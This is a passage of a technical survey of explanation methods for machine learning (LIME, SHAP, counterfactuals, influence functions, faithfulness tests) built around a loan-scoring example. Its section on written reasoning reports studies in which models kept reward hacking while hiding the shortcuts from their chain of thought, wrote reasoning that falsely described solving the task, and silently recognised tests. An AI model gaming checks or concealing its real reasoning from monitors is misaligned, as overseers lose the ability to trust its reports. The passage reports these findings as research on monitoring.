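The sum runs over altered copies z of the input. For each copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of the original remain. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for making g complicated. The procedure is as follows:

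1. Divide the input into parts that people recognise, such as words, patches of an image or features in a table.
2. Make many copies with random parts removed, and run the model on each.
3. Weight each copy by π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D measures its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Select at most K parts and fit a linear formula to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

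For the lender, "removing" a feature could mean replacing the applicant's value with the average customer's. There are then eight possible copies, and a linear formula fits their scores perfectly:

g = 1.2 − 0.5·(income) − 0.4·(debt) − 0.6·(years in job)

Each bracket is 1 if the copy keeps the applicant's own value and 0 if not. If the lender set K to 2, the explanation would omit debt because it has the smallest effect, and the applicant would not learn that debt counted.

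More complex models are not exactly linear even near one input, so g is only an approximation and its coefficients depend on σ, K and the random copies. The way the input is divided also limits what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No patch of the image is responsible for that label, so patches cannot explain it.

LIME can still expose simple faults. The researchers trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of unseen posts. LIME showed that one prediction rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

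LIME needs only query access to the model, but it makes many queries. Explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the record, took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes. Anyone who can send enough queries can run LIME themselves, even if the company withholds such explanations. The output discloses a small working copy of the model that is roughly valid near the explained record.

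### Shapley values and SHAP

Ribeiro and colleagues had to choose a weighting for the altered copies, and different weightings can give different coefficients. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that one particular weighting turns the coefficients into Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. In an explanation, the members are the features and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and a starting value. For M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

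φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(M − |S| − 1)!/M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S take the applicant's values and the rest keep their starting values. The result is the average change in the output when feature i switches from its starting value to the applicant's, taken over all possible orders of switching the features one at a time.

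Starting from the average customer, whose score is 1.2, the three features can be switched to the applicant's values in six orders. Because the lender's formula is linear, each switch has the same effect in every order: income lowers the score by 0.5, debt by 0.4 and time in the job by 0.6. The Shapley values are therefore −0.5, −0.4 and −0.6, the same as the Integrated Gradients.

For linear models with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the shortcut φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. The paper gives the starting value as the constant in the model's formula, which would be −1.0 here. However, adding the three values produces the model's prediction of −0.3 for the applicant only when the starting value is the average prediction of 1.2.

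The averaging matters when features interact. Suppose the lender subtracts another 0.6 points when a person has both a debt above 10 and less than three years in the job. The applicant's score falls to −0.9. Whichever of the two features switches later triggers the penalty. Each switches later in half of the orders, so averaging gives each feature half of the penalty. The Shapley values become −0.5 for income, −0.7 for debt and −0.9 for time in the job, which add up to the new gap of −2.1.

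They also depend on which output the lender explains. With the original formula, the lender could explain the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Of the eight mixtures of the applicant and the average customer, only the one with all the applicant's values leads to a refusal. The decision therefore changes only when the last feature is switched to the applicant's value, whichever feature that is, so each feature gets −1/3. Time in the job lowers the score most, but it contributes no more to the refusal than income or debt does.

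Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores and the starting value add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: an absent feature gets zero.
- Consistency: if a change to the model makes a feature matter at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) stresses that this uniqueness holds only for a given definition of v(S). The interventional version of v(S) fills in the missing features from reference data, regardless of the known features' values. The conditional version uses the average prediction among people who share the known values.

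The two versions agree only when the features are independent. Suppose that customers with an income of 30 have been in their jobs for an average of four years instead of five, and that customers with two years in the job have an average income of 38. Debt is unrelated to either. In the conditional version, learning the applicant's income first lowers the expected score by 0.5 directly and by another 0.2 because customers with that income have, on average, spent less time in the job. Learning the time in the job first lowers the score by 0.6 directly and by another 0.1 because customers with that much time in the job have a lower average income. Averaging over the orders in which the features can be learned gives income and time in the job −0.55 each and leaves debt at −0.4. Income and time in the job are now tied as the leading reasons, although the model, the applicant's record and the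 overall averages are unchanged.

Researchers must also choose between Shapley values and other methods whose scores add up to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two such methods on the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at zero until both numbers have switched from their baseline values to their input values. They concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature attribution is free of assumptions, and propose that studies report the value function, reference, path, range of altered inputs and propagation rule they used.

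An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2^M groups of features. That is 8 for the lender, but more than a billion for 30 features. Programs therefore take samples. Kernel SHAP, the version that resembles LIME, fits a linear formula to altered copies with the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1)/[C(M, k)·k·(M − k)]

Here k is the number of features the copy keeps and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose them. With ten features, a copy that keeps one feature counts 70 times as much as one that keeps five. Faster versions for particular model types, such as decision trees, use the model's internals.

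Kernel SHAP needs query access and a set of reference records. It discloses a score for each feature and usually the starting value, which is an average over the reference group. The scores also depend on the explained person's values, so a SHAP report contains information about that person even if it leaves out those values.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual describes a different input and leaves the applicant to compare it with the real one. In its basic form, the method looks for the nearest input x* that the model would treat differently:

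x* = the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to the model approving x′

The function d measures the distance between two inputs. For the refused applicant, one counterfactual is a debt of 9 instead of 12, because 1.5 − 0.9 + 0.4 − 1.0 = 0 and the lender approves at zero. An income of 36 would also be enough, as would 3.5 years in the job.

None of these is necessarily the nearest. Using straight-line distance, with money in thousands of euros and time in years, the nearest approved point changes all three features slightly, to an income of about 30.3, a debt of 11.4 and 3.1 years in the job. If the lender records money in single euros, the nearest point leaves income and debt almost unchanged but adds 1.5 years in the job, because a change of one year now counts the same as a change of one euro. Dividing each change by how much the feature normally varies removes this dependence on units,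 but the developer still has to decide which differences matter.

Most people would find the debt of 9 more useful than the mixture. Schwalbe and Finzel list properties that researchers want from counterfactuals: a valid input close to the original, few changed features, changes that the person can make, and consistency with known causal relations. The last is easy to overlook. If the applicant needs six months to pay the debt down to 9, their time in the job will have risen to 2.5 years by then. A debt of 10 would then be enough, so following the original advice would mean paying off 1,000 euros more than necessary.

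In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) brought counterfactuals into the debate on EU data protection law and discussed using them to understand a decision, contest it or change future decisions. A counterfactual can be found by repeatedly querying the model, without access to its internals. Gradients make the search faster where they are available.

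The recipient of a counterfactual learns a point on or near the decision boundary, and the direction and size of a change that reaches it, but does not see any weights. Several counterfactuals for the same person disclose more. In the lender's case, changing the debt to 9, the income to 36 or the years in the job to 3.5 gives three points on a flat boundary, which are enough to determine all of it. Some programs choose the counterfactual from real records instead of constructing one, so the explanation is another customer's data.

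### Influence functions

Feature attributions and counterfactuals treat the model as given. Influence functions trace a prediction back to the training records that shaped it. The direct way to measure a record's influence is to remove it and train the model again, but doing this for every record is usually too slow. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an approximation from statistics. If z is one of n training records and θ stands for the model's parameters, removing z changes the parameters by about

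(1/n)·H⁻¹·∇L(z)

L(z) is the penalty that the record contributes in training, and ∇L(z) shows how that penalty changes with each parameter. H is the table of second derivatives of the average penalty, called the Hessian. It measures how strongly the other records resist a change in the parameters. The effect on the penalty for a new case is then

(1/n)·∇L(new case)ᵀ·H⁻¹·∇L(z)

A positive number means that removing the record would make the model worse on the new case.

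To estimate the size of the effect, we can simplify the lender example by fixing the three weights and letting only the constant, −1.0, change. H is then a single number, the average of p(1 − p) over the training records. In this example, there are 1,000 past loans and the average is 0.18. For a past borrower with average features, p is 0.77, and the derivative of the penalty is 0.77 if the borrower defaulted and −0.23 if they repaid. Removing a default would raise the constant, and so the applicant's score, by about 0.77/(1,000 × 0.18) = 0.0043. Removing a repaid loan would lower it by about 0.0013. The default has more than three times the influence because the model gave default a probability of only 0.23, compared with 0.77 for repayment.

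Influential training records are not always the ones most similar to the input. Koh and Liang found that training on a picture of a handwritten 7 could make a model less likely to recognise another 7, because the model treated the two as very different. A search for the nearest training pictures would have missed this.

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by calculating only its products with particular vectors. Their formula assumes that the average penalty has a single lowest point. This is normally true for logistic regression but is not true for deep networks, where the result is a rougher approximation.

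This method needs the training records as well as the model's gradients, so normally only the developer can run it. If the developer shares the full result, the explanation consists of training records. Shokri and colleagues add that when someone asks about a record in the training set, the method frequently returns that same record. The method might instead return only an influence score or an anonymous description of the record, but either would still be derived from an identifiable person's data.

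### Global surrogates

A global surrogate is a readable model that imitates the original across the whole range of inputs. The developer collects a set of inputs, runs the original model f on them, and trains a simple model g to reproduce the answers:

g minimises Σ ℓ(f(xⱼ), g(xⱼ)) + Ω(g)

Here ℓ is a penalty for disagreement, Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and the sum covers the collected inputs. The formula resembles LIME's, but without the weights that favour inputs close to one person's. The surrogate is trained on f's outputs rather than the true outcomes, so it also learns f's mistakes.

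Suppose the lender's surrogate is the single rule "refuse if income is below 35". It agrees with the original model on the refused applicant, the average customer, and the approved customer with an income of 40, a debt of 6 and two years in the job. But it refuses someone with an income of 30, a debt of 4 and five years in the job, whom the original would approve with a score of 1.1. Its fidelity, the share of cases in which it agrees with the original, is therefore three out of four on this set. A deeper tree could agree more often but would be harder to read.

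Schwalbe and Finzel describe several ways to extract rules or trees. TREPAN needs only the original model's answers, while DeepRED works backwards through a network's layers and so needs its intermediate results. They also include methods that explain one feature's overall effect without building a full imitation of the model. A partial dependence plot is computed by setting that feature to one value for everyone in a dataset, averaging the predictions, and repeating this for other values. For the lender's income feature, the plot is the line 0.05·income − 0.8.

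Building a model-agnostic surrogate requires query access to the original model and a suitable set of inputs. Everyone who receives the surrogate, including people who never applied for a loan, gets an approximation of the entire decision logic. Oksuz and colleagues note that limits on queries no longer help once an organisation has released the surrogate, because recipients can study their own copy indefinitely.

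### A language model's written reasoning

Several kinds of output from newer models do not fit these divisions well. A lender might ask a language model to assess an application and write out its reasoning before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought. The output might state that the applicant's debt is 40% of income and that the risk is therefore too high. This resembles a local text explanation in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' scheme, but their six classes are for post-hoc methods, and here no separate method runs after the model has finished.

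A language model produces each word from all the words before it, so reasoning written before the answer is part of the input to the answer. Reasons written after the answer cannot have affected it and are only an additional output. ISO/IEC lists "rationale-based processing" and "rationale generation as auxiliary output" as separate methods, and classifies both as architecture- and task-driven approaches rather than post-hoc ones. Schwalbe and Finzel's self-explaining class covers only explanations produced as an additional output.

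Surveys of language models do not agree on how to classify chain-of-thought. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) divides the field by model architecture and discusses chain-of-thought alongside feature attribution. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) sorts research into local, global and mechanistic, and mentions self-generated rationales as a further problem for explainability to address. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls chain-of-thought "a particularly contested approach to explainability". Much of the dispute is about whether the text faithfully describes the model, but classifying it first requires deciding whether it is an explanation, part of what needs explaining, or both.

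For an assessment of disclosure, a written rationale counts as an explanation as soon as the lender gives it to someone. Producing it requires access only to the model's ordinary output. A SHAP report for this lender would always contain three scores and a starting value, but a written rationale can repeat anything in the application or in other documents the model has read, so its contents are much harder to predict.

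### Attention maps

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. As it processes one token, it gives every other available token a match score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. An attention map displays the weights, often as shading over the text.

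Attention weights are part of the model's own calculation, so a map of them is in one sense built in. But it looks like a post-hoc heat map, and readers may mistake it for a feature attribution. An attribution is meant to estimate how much the final answer would change without a given token, whereas the weights show how much information a layer took from each position. There are also many maps for each text, since a network with 32 layers and 32 sets of weights per layer produces 1,024 of them.

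Schwalbe and Finzel list attention maps as an output of self-explaining models, but elsewhere use the same phrase for heat maps that gradient methods produce. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) puts attention in a separate category from gradient-based, feature attribution and example-based methods, and notes that its categories overlap. It reports that attention weights can sometimes change without much effect on the prediction, so researchers often treat the maps as a visual aid. Whoever produces a map needs access to the attention weights the network computes for the input text. Anyone who receives the map learns some of the model's intermediate results, whether or not those results explain the answer.

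### Descriptions of internal features

Some explanations concern a part of the model instead of a prediction. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what the internal parts of a network do. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activity h as a sum of patterns:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The patterns d₁, d₂, … come from a long list that the autoencoder learns, and b is a constant. For any one text, most of the strengths a₁, a₂, … are zero. Researchers call the patterns features, although they are not input features like income. A person or a language model then describes each feature in words, perhaps as "mentions of unpaid debt". *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) proposes a way to generate these descriptions from the features' internal representations.

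The result is a text description of a numerical simplification of one part of a model. It doesn't fit the usual division by scope, because it applies to every input that activates the feature but covers only a tiny part of the model's behaviour. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had already proposed a second taxonomy for deep learning, with criteria such as layers and representation vectors. Schwalbe and Finzel place these explanations under inner representation and divide them into explanations of single units, directions and whole layers.

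Recent taxonomies give the inside of the model a branch of its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes behavioural, attributional, concept-based and mechanistic methods. Concept-based methods include probes, small models that test whether a layer contains information about a chosen idea. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts by input features, the knowledge inside the model and training samples. Zhang and colleagues make a similar three-way division and show that the same few techniques recur in each part:

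| Technique | Scores for input features | Scores for training records | Scores for internal parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove one item | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Average over combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Follow gradients along a path | Integrated Gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
| Fit a linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

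Unlike the six older classes, this grid separates what an explanation is about from how it is calculated. For privacy, the columns matter more than the rows. SHAP and Data Shapley use the same formula, but SHAP scores an applicant's income and debt, while Data Shapley scores each past borrower. Counterfactuals and written reasoning don't fit the grid because they don't assign scores. Descriptions of internal features don't fit either, because they state what a part of the model represents, not how much it contributed.

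Under some classifications, such descriptions are not explanations. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reserves "explainability" for justifying individual predictions and uses "interpretability" for understanding a model's internal mechanisms. An organisation that adopted this wording could leave internal descriptions out of a review of its explanations. Producing these descriptions requires full access to the network's activity and usually a large collection of texts to run through it. Publishing them reveals to outsiders which subjects the network represents separately. If the published examples come from the training data, some of that data is disclosed too.

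## Whether an explanation is true to the model

LIME, SHAP and the other explanation methods return an explanation for any model they can run on, whether or not it is correct. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model computes. The lender can check its three shortfalls against its own formula, but nobody can check a heat map for a network with millions of parameters that way. Researchers have therefore developed indirect tests, each of which misses something.

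### What faithfulness is not

An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to the person who reads it. "We refused you because your income is low" is plausible for almost any lender, including one whose model ignores income. A faithful explanation can also seem absurd. If a model diagnoses disease from a watermark in the corner of an X-ray, a heat map should highlight the watermark.

Stability means that similar inputs, or repeated runs on the same input, get similar explanations. A letter that gave debt as the reason for every refusal would be stable but often false. A faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly because the model's output does. For example, the lender's model applies an extra 0.6-point penalty when an applicant has both a debt above 10 and a short time in the job. Two applicants with the same income, two years in the job, and debts of 9.9 and 10.1 are nearly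 identical, but their scores differ by 0.62. An explanation that treated them alike would be wrong about at least one of them.

An explanation is useful if it helps someone do something. "You would have got the loan with 3.5 years in the job" is true of the lender's original formula, but it doesn't help an applicant who needs the money this month.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation scores highest and measures how much the prediction changes. If the explanation is faithful, removing those features should change the prediction more than removing others.

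The lender could replace the refused applicant's values one at a time with the average customer's. Replacing the time in the job raises the score from −0.3 to 0.3, replacing the income raises it to 0.2, and replacing the debt raises it to 0.1. This matches the order of the Shapley values, but the match is less impressive because the test and the explanation both used the average customer. If the replacement values come from the approved customer who also has two years in the job, replacing the debt raises the score most. The test therefore favours explanation methods that "remove" a value in the same way as the test.

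A test that removes one feature at a time can also miss redundant reasons. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a debt above 10 or less than three years in the job. The applicant meets both conditions, so replacing either value alone leaves the refusal in place, and the test would suggest that neither feature mattered. Deletion can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as photographs with grey squares, and the prediction may then change because the input is strange.

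One way to avoid the strange inputs is to train a new model without the features that the explanation ranked highest, a test known as Remove and Retrain. A large fall in accuracy suggests that those features mattered. However, if income and rent rise together, a model retrained without income can use rent instead, so its accuracy may barely fall even though the original model relied on income. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, add that people often use explanations when they have no access to the underlying model, so they can't retrain it. Researchers can also compare an explanation with the features' true importance, but they rarely know this outside artificial examples.

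### Tests with randomised models

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed the more modest check of seeing whether the explanation changes when the model does. Saliency maps are heat maps that mark the parts of an input, usually an image, that seem relevant to a prediction.

In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, and compared the new map with the original at each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest unchanged. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the same type of network on the shuffled data. These networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images by memorising the wrong labels, but did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared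 these networks' maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argue that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations never described the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

The networks ranged from a small one for handwritten digits to Inception v3, a large image classifier. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Guided Backprop's map by Grad-CAM's. Both failed, and their maps showed no change however many layers the researchers randomised.

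With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when they included the signs of the scores, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost immediately. The scores also depend on how much each pixel's value differs from the baseline, so with a black baseline a bright object shows up almost regardless of the gradients. Someone looking only at the pictures could easily mistake the map of a randomised network for a real explanation. To make the same point, the researchers used an edge detector, a filter that draws the outlines in a picture without using a model, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

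Passing the tests shows only that a map depends on the weights. A map that scrambled the correct scores into the wrong places would also depend on them. Failing is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. Guided Backprop passed when the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. When a picture contains a single object, a map of that object looks right for nearly any model.

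The tests are still used, however. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes both and notes that some methods that do well on other measures fail them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a new image classifier and found that its maps changed a great deal. It concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which is a stronger claim than the test can support.

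### Disagreement between methods

Another approach is to run several explanation methods and see whether they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the result. They did not expect the raw numbers to match.

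By those standards, three methods disagree even about the lender's formula:

| Method | Income | Debt | Years in job | Order by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.20 | job, debt, income |
| Gradient × input | 1.5 | −1.2 | 0.4 | income, debt, job |
| Shapley values | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 | job, income, debt |

The first two rankings are exact opposites. The gradient and the Shapley values both rank time in the job first, but with opposite signs. Yet all nine numbers are correct, because each method measures something different. Disagreement between the explanations therefore does not prove that any of them is unfaithful.

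Krishna and colleagues measured how common such conflicts are. They compared six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad) on two tables of personal data, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs. For a neural network trained on the records of 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly reversed order for multiple defendants. Gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked image patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on single pixels was 0.001.

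The explanation methods disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods go wrong in different ways. That may explain part of the disagreement, but the methods also disagreed about logistic regression, where anyone can read the weights, so some of the conflict must come from the methods measuring different things.

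Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that their explanations are true to the model, because two methods can share a baseline and miss the same things. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) showed that developers can train a model so that explanation methods agree about it more often, so agreement depends partly on how the model was trained.

Krishna and colleagues found little sign that people can tell which explanation is right. They showed about two dozen academics and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When the explanations conflicted, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time. Such choices reflect a method's reputation as much as its accuracy. User studies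 can show whether an explanation persuades or helps people, but they can test faithfulness only if the researchers already know what the model does, for instance because they planted a fault in it. An earlier study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which Krishna and colleagues cite, found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at noticing a model's mistakes.

### What feature scores cannot settle

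Even a correctly calculated score may not answer the reader's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this for a large group of methods, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The methods in this group have two properties:

- Completeness, already familiar from Integrated Gradients: the scores add up to the output's difference from its baseline average.
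- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose the refused applicant wants to know whether earning slightly more would help. Model A is the lender's formula, in which every extra thousand euros of income adds 0.05 points. In model B, each extra thousand lowers the score by 0.05 points between 28,000 and 32,000 euros, then raises it by 0.075 points between 32,000 and 40,000. Debt and time in the job affect the score the same way in both models. Between the applicant's income of 30,000 euros and the average customer's 40,000, model B's score falls by 0.1 points and then rises by 0.6, for the same total gain of 0.5 points as in model A. With the average customer as the baseline, any complete and linear method therefore attributes −0.5 points to income in both models, even though a small raise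 would increase the applicant's score in model A and lower it in model B.

No rule for reading the scores can get round this. If a rule answers "a raise would help" with probability q when it sees these scores, it is right about model A with probability q and about model B with probability 1 − q. The two always add up to 1, which is also what tossing a coin achieves. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours a user might want to tell apart, provided two conditions hold:

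1. The feature can vary around its present value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. A single training record outside that range is enough.
2. The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear formulas do not, so the theorem does not apply to a user who knows that the lender's model is linear.

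The theorem concerns guarantees across every model in the family, so it doesn't show how often the scores mislead people about the networks that developers actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answered this by testing the methods on eight standard datasets of tables and images, and found that the methods could fail on average as well.

This mistake is common. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patient survival. A score of zero does not imply this, because a model's output can be the same at the input and the baseline but vary greatly between them.

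Their alternative is for the applicant, or someone acting for them, to request the model's scores for several incomes. Model B returns −0.35 at an income of 31 and −0.10 at 36, while model A returns −0.25 and 0. This takes more queries and covers only the incomes tested, but the results are correct for those incomes. The plain gradient also works for very small changes, since it is 0.05 for one model and −0.05 for the other.

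*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features. Suppose the lender records both income and monthly deposits, which carry nearly the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on deposits. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and deposits first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked. The paper's theorems are machine-checked in the proof language Lean.

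For boosted decision trees, the same paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the two features' scores, where ρ is the correlation between the features. At a correlation of 0.9, one feature would score about five times as high as the other, although the paper adds a correction to match its experiments. A change in explanations after retraining is therefore not always a defect of the method. Combining the explanations of many models gives steadier scores, but the result describes the whole group, and only one of those models refused the applicant.

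### Written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning is easy to read, so it seems plausible by default. But it can leave out whatever decided the answer, or describe steps that played no part in it. To measure this, researchers need evidence of what the model did that doesn't come from the written reasoning.

Shortcuts provide such evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for answers that pass a check, and it may learn to pass the check without doing the task properly. Researchers call this reward hacking. The answer often shows signs of the shortcut, so researchers can look for those signs and then see whether the reasoning mentions the shortcut.

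*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model kept taking them, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

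Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Over the same period, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking while it grew. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the frequency of such terms stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty made them less frequent. Both percentages come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so they do not describe Gemini 4 Argon. They also cover only the shortcuts that Google knew how to recognise.

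A penalty that isn't aimed at shortcuts can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training openly available models with a common penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to those it produced before training. The trained model took shortcuts, but its reasoning described actually solving the problem.

Pachocki and co-authors at OpenAI (2026) expect written reasoning to become a less faithful guide to how models solve problems as models grow more capable. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examines two warning signs. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, because a model that can do this need not include its real work in the text. The second is how well a model can control what its reasoning looks like. Models that were better at predicting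 text did better without written reasoning, as did models with certain designs. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect.

Tests of the latest models also suggest that AI reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

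### Explaining large models from the inside

If the text is unreliable, the obvious alternative is to examine the model's internal activity. For years, researchers aimed to break a network into understandable parts and describe how they work together, but two of the leading teams have since moved away from that goal. According to Smith in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team did so during 2025 and now tries to solve specific safety problems and measure the results.

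Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the interpretability team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the team thinks translating internal activity into text is more tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

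*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these tools, which consists of two copies of the language model. The first copy turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised some situations as tests without saying so.

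The training does not directly reward true descriptions. A description has to carry enough information for the second copy to rebuild the numbers, but it could do that and still be partly false as a human would read it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with other methods, which is sensible but hard to do for every description a monitor produces.

Not everyone accepts that the more ambitious programme has stalled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, were easy to interpret. Cammarata finds that 99–100% of them are after ordinary improvements to the design that keep the size and training data the same. If this holds more widely, researchers could avoid one source of unfaithfulness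 by studying the network itself instead of a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, that only approximates it. But a neuron that seems easy to interpret shows only that its explanation is plausible, and researchers would still have to show how thousands of such neurons combine to produce one decision.

### Misleading and still revealing

A false or misread explanation can cause harm. If the lender uses model B, an applicant who sees −0.5 next to income may take on extra work, earn 2,000 euros more, and find that the score has dropped from −0.3 to −0.4. A doctor who trusts a heat map that would look the same for an untrained network may accept a diagnosis for a reason the model never used. Research reviewed by Pachl, Langer and colleagues in *A View on Vulnerabilites* shows that an owner can also make standard explanations conceal a feature that the model uses. It is hard for the recipient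 to discover any of this. Metikoš warns that, without the technical information that the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment excluded, outsiders may find it nearly impossible to assess the explanations independently.

An explanation can disclose data even if it is not true to the model. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work by Nie and colleagues suggesting that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input image. A map that reveals little about the model could therefore show its recipient much of a patient's scan. The text descriptions of internal activity, which were not trained to be faithful, revealed traits of users, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the context. An outsider can also learn the exact difference between model B's scores at two incomes from the −0.5 that misleads the applicant. A privacy review therefore has to include explanations that fail faithfulness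 tests.

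## What explanations reveal about training records

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the record, or most of it.

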